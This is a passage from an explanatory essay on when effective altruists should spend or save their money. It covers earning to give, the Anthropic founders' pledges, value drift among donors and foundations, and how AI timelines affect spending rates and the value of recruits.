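The model led him to drop this argument. For a patient movement, the ratio of money to people fluctuates around a rising trend. If total spending grows by 5% a year, wages grow by 3% and membership stays constant, spending per member, measured in years of wages, is about 2.6 times higher after fifty years. A donor who saves because they expect money to be scarce later may therefore find it more plentiful than ever relative to people. Sempere and Trammell wrote in November 2021 that the 2020 argument "was incorrect",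 and that earning to give had plausibly become, and would continue to become, less valuable relative to direct work.

They also made a more tentative case against earning to give in general. If a patient movement can hire outsiders, it eventually does, while its own members do direct work or recruit. It gains nothing by sending members out to earn wages while paying outsiders the same wages. If it can't hire outsiders, its members are even harder to replace, so it has even less reason to send them out to earn. The argument applies to the long run, and a young movement without much money may well need members who earn to give.

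*Earning to give may be the best option for patient EAs*, a forum post from the same period, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues against the view, which Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours had defended, that most effective altruists had better uses for their time than earning to give because large donors were already funding the best projects. The post argues that investing avoids this problem because a fund can wait for better projects to appear. It relies on a Founders Pledge report, which estimates that a patient donor has a 70% chance of doing more good by investing than by giving now, and that investing does nine times as much good on average. The average is so high because a fund can't lose more than all its money but could grow many times over.

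Sempere and Trammell's argument weakens this case considerably. Investing postpones diminishing returns, and they will be worse when the fund is spent if the movement's money has outgrown its membership. The nine-fold figure also compares investing with giving now, not with direct work or recruitment, and the Founders Pledge report left open whether recruitment beats financial investment. The post says people should choose between earning and recruiting by which they are better at. That is sensible advice for an individual, but it doesn't show that the movement needs more earners.

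Trammell's older argument still partly applies to a donor surrounded by impatient ones. The rising trend depends on the movement as a whole saving enough, and in 2020 he thought effective altruists were spending a little too fast. If they run down their savings, a patient donor's money could become scarce and valuable again. Money can also disappear suddenly. In 2021, a reader of the model pointed out that the movement's apparent surplus owed a lot to a long rise in share prices and to the crypto exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, planned to give most of his fortune away. The reader warned that FTX could easily lose 90% of its value, and it collapsed the following year.

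### The money from Anthropic

A larger sum may now be coming from the AI company Anthropic, many of whose early employees had ties to effective altruism. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that all seven of its co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. *Forbes* estimated that each had $3.7 billion, which would make the pledges worth about $21 billion, roughly twice what Open Philanthropy had in 2020. That estimate used an earlier valuation of the company at $183 billion. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that investors valued it at $380 billion in February, and that current and former staff could then sell up to $6 billion of their shares. If the founders' stakes rose in proportion, their pledges would be worth about $43 billion.

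Most of this wealth is still on paper. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) still described Anthropic's stock-market listing as a future event. The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* forecasts that listings by Anthropic, OpenAI and others will bring the movement tens of billions of dollars while it is still recovering from FTX. Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* describes charities already talking to potential donors. But share prices can fall before anyone sells, and people who have pledged to give money away haven't necessarily pledged it to effective altruist causes.

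If even half of the $21 billion arrives, the typical person has much less reason to earn to give. Someone who donates $50,000 a year for forty years gives $2 million, so it would take more than 5,000 such careers to match that half. The effect on recruitment is less obvious. If charities could hire everyone they needed at market wages, the new money wouldn't change the ideal recruitment budget, unless the movement previously couldn't afford it. But when charities are short of people with rare skills or a strong commitment to the cause, they can't fill the gap just by offering higher pay, and the new money makes each such person more valuable. AI safety is probably closer to this second situation, so the new money should strengthen the case for recruitment there.

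For a small donor, it's also a reason to give soon. Organisations need time to hire and train staff before they can use a lot more money, so a grant that helps them prepare may be worth more before the billions arrive than after. Some work may stay short of money even then. For example, donors who own shares in an AI company stand to lose money if campaigns to halt AI development succeed, so those campaigns might still badly need funding from people who earn to give elsewhere.

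### What the model leaves out

The model treats every member as identical, which matters because a few people can earn thousands of times more than others. Anthropic's founders are an extreme example. Sempere and Trammell accept that earning to give might still be right for people whose earning power far exceeds their talent for direct work or recruitment. One reply to the forum post on earning to give noted that effective altruists who had started risky companies had done much better on average than an index fund. That average depends on a handful of enormous successes, and most people who take such risks will have little to donate.

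The movement in the model can't recruit donors for their money, although a single rich recruit may bring in more money than hundreds of ordinary members. One author thought that including such donors would only strengthen the conclusion about earning to give, because it would make money even easier to get. The model also leaves out the recruits that good work might attract. Sempere doubted that including them would change much, since people would hardly be more impressed by a movement that gave twice as many billions to the poor. A reader answered that curing malaria would impress people far more than paying for failed attempts. If so, the model undervalues direct work, at least when its results are visible.

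The model also omits research that makes later work more effective. Trammell had told Wiblin and colleagues that such research resembles an investment. A project that makes everything a movement does afterwards 1% more effective is like a 1% increase in all the movement's resources, and it is worth doing now only if its return beats the interest rate. Even very useful research can often wait. If a movement plans to spend its money in a hundred years and the research takes twenty, the movement can start the research in year eighty, when it can afford far more. The exception is research that would change when the movement should spend.

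For longtermists, the model's most serious omission is that the movement can't reduce δ. The model takes the chance of extinction as given, although many longtermists most want to fund work that prevents it. Suppose a movement has $20 billion and can cut the risk that a catastrophe destroys everything this year from 1% to 0.9%. That raises the expected value of its savings by about 0.1%, or $20 million, before counting any lives saved. This project could be worth funding at once, even for a movement that should otherwise save nearly everything, and more such projects are likely to exist if the risk in the next few decades is higher.

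## How value drift and AI timelines change the answer

Value drift affects a fund and a movement differently. If the trustees of a lone fund adopt other aims, the donor loses everything at once, so the yearly chance of this adds to δ. A large movement carries on when one member drifts away, so steady losses among many separate donors act more like a lower return. This distinction affects spending because, in the logarithmic case, a higher δ raises the share of the fund to spend each year, while a lower return leaves that share unchanged.

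### How long funds keep to their purpose

Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that he had taken a cursory look at foundations and similar institutions set up over the past thousand years, most of them in the past few hundred. For those intended to last and with fairly well-defined aims, he very tentatively estimated the combined rate of drift and seizure at 0.5% a year, or an average life of about 200 years. Medieval religious orders, for example, often began with vows of poverty and had palaces two centuries later. Reformers then broke away to restore the original rule, but the old order kept the money. Trammell left out family trusts, which had done badly, because he thought a large foundation would not resemble one.

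A sceptic who debated Trammell online started from a much more pessimistic estimate, that 99% of businesses and organisations fail within a century. That is about 4.6% a year, nearly enough to cancel a 5% return. The sceptic also pointed to waqfs, charitable endowments that Islamic law made perpetual. There were probably tens of thousands of them, and very few survive. A trust that avoids seizure can still invest badly. The estate of the American Wellington R. Burt shrank from about $400 million to $100 million in real terms over almost a century, while the American economy grew enormously.

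Trammell sees the waqfs as a partial success. He says they came to own between a tenth and a third of the economies of Egypt, Persia and the Ottoman Empire, and mostly carried out their missions until expropriation or the First World War ended them. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, he adds that their failures were not independent. If a region has a 0.5% chance of being conquered each year, a waqf there has a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. A billion small waqfs in that region would all fall together, which would make survival look far rarer than it is. This is a fair statistical point, but it only makes the record less informative and gives no reason to think the true annual rate is as low as 0.5%. The endowments of ancient Rome, medieval England and the Islamic world also did not all fall to one event.

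Uncertainty about the rate of value drift favours saving, as uncertainty about returns does. If the rate is known to be 0.5% a year, a fund has a 22% chance of lasting 300 years. If the rate is equally likely to be 0% or 1%, the chance is 52%, because the fund is certain to last if the rate is 0%.

Michael Dickens, who had corrected Bergal's simulation, used Trammell's 0.5% in his 2020 estimate of the philanthropic discount rate. He put the risk of nationwide asset seizure at no more than 0.05% a year, because only two of 23 major countries, Russia and China, had confiscated investors' assets wholesale since 1900. He put the risk of extinction at 0.2% or less. His estimates of the chance that AI would make money useless, by killing everyone or by making everyone rich, ranged from almost nothing to 3%. He gave a total of 0.5% to 2.3% for institutions, though the upper ends of his ranges add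 up to about 3.7%.

Those totals leave out changes in the opportunities to do good, which Dickens thought could be worth anything from −10% to +10% a year. That range is wide enough to outweigh everything else in the estimate, so a better figure for drift alone would not be enough to decide when to give. Opportunities improve as donors learn which projects work, but worsen as other funders take the best ones. For global poverty, his best guess was an overall rate of 0.5% to 1%. For more neglected causes, he thought the gains from learning would make the rate negative, so donors should postpone most spending until learning slowed.

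### How long people stay

People's values drift much faster than institutions' do. Joey Savoie's *Empirical data on value drift* (2018) covers 38 people he met during his first year in effective altruism and stayed in touch with. All had called themselves effective altruists for at least six months and had acted on it, for example by taking a giving pledge or running a group. Of the 16 who gave roughly half their income or made an equivalent effort, nine were still at that level five years later. Of the 22 who gave around a tenth, eight were still at that level.

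That is a loss of 55% overall, or about 16% a year. But Savoie thought about three-quarters of those who left the 50% level had only dropped to the 10% level, so about two of the 16 in the first group had given up altogether.

Ben Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on 'value drift'*, compared this with five other samples. He counted people as dropouts only if they had stopped both engaging with the community and doing work that it considers high-impact. Of 69 people at a 2014 retreat, about ten had dropped out six years later, but only one of the 24 speakers had. Of 17 people on the early team of the Centre for Effective Altruism, three had dropped out after nine years and two were less involved.

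Losses looked higher in a broader sample. About 1,500 people took the movement's survey in 2014, and in 2018 only 885 respondents said they had joined by 2014, which suggests a loss of about 40% in four years. This method counts anyone who skipped the later survey as lost. Matching email addresses suggested that only 16% remained, but that figure is probably far too low because people change addresses.

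Todd concluded that friends and colleagues in the movement keep people involved, and made rough estimates for different groups. The table shows these and Savoie's figures as yearly rates, with the break-even cost of a recruit recalculated for each, using the same illustrative wage of $50,000, return of 6% and growth of 3% as before.

| Group | Lost or less involved after five years | Yearly rate (d) | Break-even cost |
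|---|---|---|---|
| Most engaged 500 or so (Todd) | 10% | 2.1% | $980,000 |
| Most engaged 2,000 or so (Todd) | 20% | 4.5% | $670,000 |
| Keen, but without close social ties (Todd) | 30% | 7.1% | $490,000 |
| Giving pledgers not otherwise involved (Todd) | 40% | 10.2% | $380,000 |
| Savoie's 38 contacts | 55% | 16.1% | $260,000 |

The recruit worth $625,000 at a 5% attrition rate is worth about $278,000 at 15%. Whether a programme is worth its cost can therefore depend on whether its recruits make friends in the movement. Keeping existing members can also be as valuable as finding new ones. Halving attrition from 10% to 5% raises the value of each member's future work by about $240,000, and Dickens thought that few people had tried to reduce drift, so cheap ways to do it probably remained.

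These yearly rates are calculated as if people were equally likely to leave at any time, but Todd expected losses to slow. He guessed that a highly engaged person had about a 70% chance of staying for a whole career. But most of the people in his samples were under 35, and he did not know how children and mortgages would affect whether they stayed. He also assumed that the movement would continue in roughly its existing form and warned, two years before FTX collapsed, that it had not yet been through a major scandal.

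Giving pledges have a longer record. Wildeford's *EA Survey 2018* cites Giving What We Can's 2014 figures, in which 1.7% of members left each year and another 4.7% stopped answering. The 2025 analysis *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization* found that many pledgers stop reporting donations soon after joining, and about 2% to 6% a year stop after that. Cohorts from about 2015 onwards stopped reporting faster than earlier ones. A pledger who stops reporting hasn't necessarily drifted, and several readers replied that they still gave but never reported it. Giving What We Can has also found that average donations rise with the years since the pledge, so larger gifts from those who stay can make up for those who leave.

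AI safety is too young a field to have comparable figures. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 78% of 72 respondents from the fellowship's first four rounds were working on AI alignment, usually within about two years of taking part. Only 46% of alumni replied, so the true share could be anywhere from 36% (if everyone who didn't reply had left the field) to 90% (if none had). In the 2025 survey in *Where do MATS alumni go?*, most respondents from each round worked at AI safety organisations, but some rounds had only four to six respondents.

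Some people who leave the movement may do harm as well as stop contributing. An informal count of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships found about 30 working at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. A donor who thinks such jobs speed up dangerous technology should subtract that harm, as well as the lost work, from the value of movement building.

### Guarding against drift

If a donor saves in an ordinary account at 6% and has a 10% chance each year of losing interest in charity, the expected amount that eventually reaches charity shrinks by about 4% a year. Savoie therefore recommended donor-advised funds, which can pay out only to registered charities. The donor can no longer spend the money on a house or a wedding, but if their aims change, they can still send it to a different kind of charity.

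Savoie made a similar argument about careers. If drift is 16% a year, someone who plans to build career capital for eight years before doing good has only about a 28% chance of still being committed at the end. If drift is 2%, the chance is about 85%. Savoie suggested gaining experience at charities instead, or choosing qualifications that are of little use elsewhere, such as a degree in development economics. This gives up some of the flexibility that makes career capital attractive, so it suits people who have good reason to doubt that they will stay committed.

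For a fund meant to outlive its donor, Trammell favoured charitable trusts. In the United States and Britain, a trust can have a legally enforceable purpose without having to pay out 5% of its assets each year. A founder can make it easy for others to sue if the trustees stray from that purpose, or set up a committee that replaces its members one at a time. Large funds may still attract government attention. Trammell mentioned a failed British proposal to impose a 5% payout rule, and hostile press coverage of the money building up in donor-advised funds. He preferred many separate funds whose owners coordinate their spending to one giant fund, which would be an easier target.

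A fund can also follow its original aims too rigidly. ScotsCare, founded centuries ago to help poor Scots in London, may now have too few poor Scots to spend its money on. Trammell did not know whether its founder cared about Scots in particular or saw their poverty as a pressing problem of the time. He thought that a donor who is certain of a simple moral theory can write it into the trust's rules, but that a less certain donor should let later trustees reconsider the trust's aims. Wiblin suggested letting an intellectual community choose the successors, with its members continuing to debate the aims. This helps protect the fund against its founder's mistakes but makes value drift more likely.

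### Trammell on transformative AI

Trammell agreed in 2020 that if AI is likely to transform society soon, donors have a brief and important chance to influence it and should spend a lot now. This holds even if the transformation goes well, because money saved for future problems would be useless if the world had already solved them. One of his critics has since argued that even a 5% chance of such a change within a century weakens the case for waiting, because rapid growth would leave donors in 2126 with fewer good uses for their money.

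But AI could also make saving more attractive by raising the rate of return or helping later donors do more good with each dollar. Better monitoring and government could make property more secure and keep institutions faithful to their founders' aims, which would lower δ. Trammell called all this speculative. He thought the case for spending now was clear if transformative AI was likely within about a decade, and ambiguous if it was further off, since a better moment to spend might come before it arrived.

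A high risk of extinction does not by itself make it urgent to spend now. Trammell and Wiblin considered rays from space that have a 1% chance each year of wiping everyone out, with no possible defence. This risk adds one percentage point to δ, so a donor who would otherwise spend 1% of a fund each year should spend 2%. If money could build a shield, paying for it now might be better than saving. The case for spending soon is strongest when the danger falls mainly in the next few years, or when work done now lowers the risk in every later year. If the danger is the same every year, a donor who waits misses the chance to reduce this year's risk but can do more about next year's.

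Some work also has to be done in order. Wiblin compared it to a building, whose top floor can't be built at the same time as the first. If the critical moment is thirty years away, a fund can't leave all the necessary research until the final year. Trammell thought diminishing returns accounted for most of this, since they already favour spreading spending over time, but he agreed that the need to do work in order was a reason to begin well in advance.

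### What a recruit is worth when time is short

Short timelines weaken the case for saving because money has fewer years to grow. They also weaken the case for recruitment, whose benefits are spread over a career. If only the next ten years count, the value of the recruit falls from $625,000 to about $344,000. If only the next five count, it falls to about $206,000, or about $73,000 if training takes the first three years.

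Over a short horizon, it also matters much less that recruits bring in others. If every 100 members bring in three more people a year at no cost, the value of a recruit rises by 60% over an unlimited future but by only 14% over ten years. This compounding was the main reason to expect investing in people to outperform an index fund.

These figures can change whether a real programme is worth funding. On the earlier assumption of a 10% effect, BlueDot's courses cost up to $350,000 for each extra career. That is well worth paying if a career is worth $625,000, but slightly too much if it is worth $344,000. To break even, Bergal's team would need its $150 million of grants to bring in about 440 extra people on the ten-year horizon, or more than 2,000 if only five years count and training takes three.

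The $50,000 a year is a wage, but a year of work just before transformative AI may be worth far more than that to someone trying to make it safe. If each year's work is worth $100,000, the recruit with a ten-year horizon is worth $688,000, more than in the original calculation. Existing researchers' work would also be worth more, so this favours recruitment over saving but not over direct work.

Some programmes lose little of their value if AI timelines are short. MATS mainly tries to speed up people who would enter the field anyway, and a researcher who starts a year earlier adds about a year's work whether the timeline is ten years or forty. But outreach to students who need several years of training loses most of its value if timelines are short.

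### How fast to spend under current forecasts

In 2022, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer modelled how quickly funders who want the arrival of artificial general intelligence to go well should spend their capital. They tentatively concluded that these funders should together spend at least 5% of it a year on reducing the risks, and in some cases as much as 35%. At the time, the funders were spending at most about 3% a year.

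Some AI timelines are now very short. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, but still saw about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

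By Trammell's test, a donor who accepts Patel's forecast should spend now, while Erdil's median falls in the range Trammell considered ambiguous. An even chance of transformative AI by the end of 2040 works out to a risk of about 5% a year, and an even chance by the end of 2030 to about 17%. If its arrival would make saved money useless and value drift adds another 0.5%, then by the rule of thumb from the logarithmic case, a fund should spend roughly 5.5% a year with the 2040 date and 17.5% with the 2030 date. Both rates are far above the 1% that Trammell used as an example. Dickens's highest figure for AI, 3%, came from a 2020 forecast with a median of 2043.

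These shares are too high if money would still be useful after transformative AI arrives. They are too low if spending can make its arrival safer, because the rule treats the risk as something nobody can change.

The same yearly risks can go into the break-even formula, assuming that a recruit's work also stops counting when transformative AI arrives. A recruit who can start at once is then worth about $385,000 if the median forecast for its arrival is 2040, and $200,000 if it is 2030. Three years of training reduce these values to roughly $260,000 and $95,000. A donor unsure which forecast to believe can still rank programmes by how soon their recruits start useful work, because training time lowers a recruit's value under both forecasts, and by a larger share under the earlier one.
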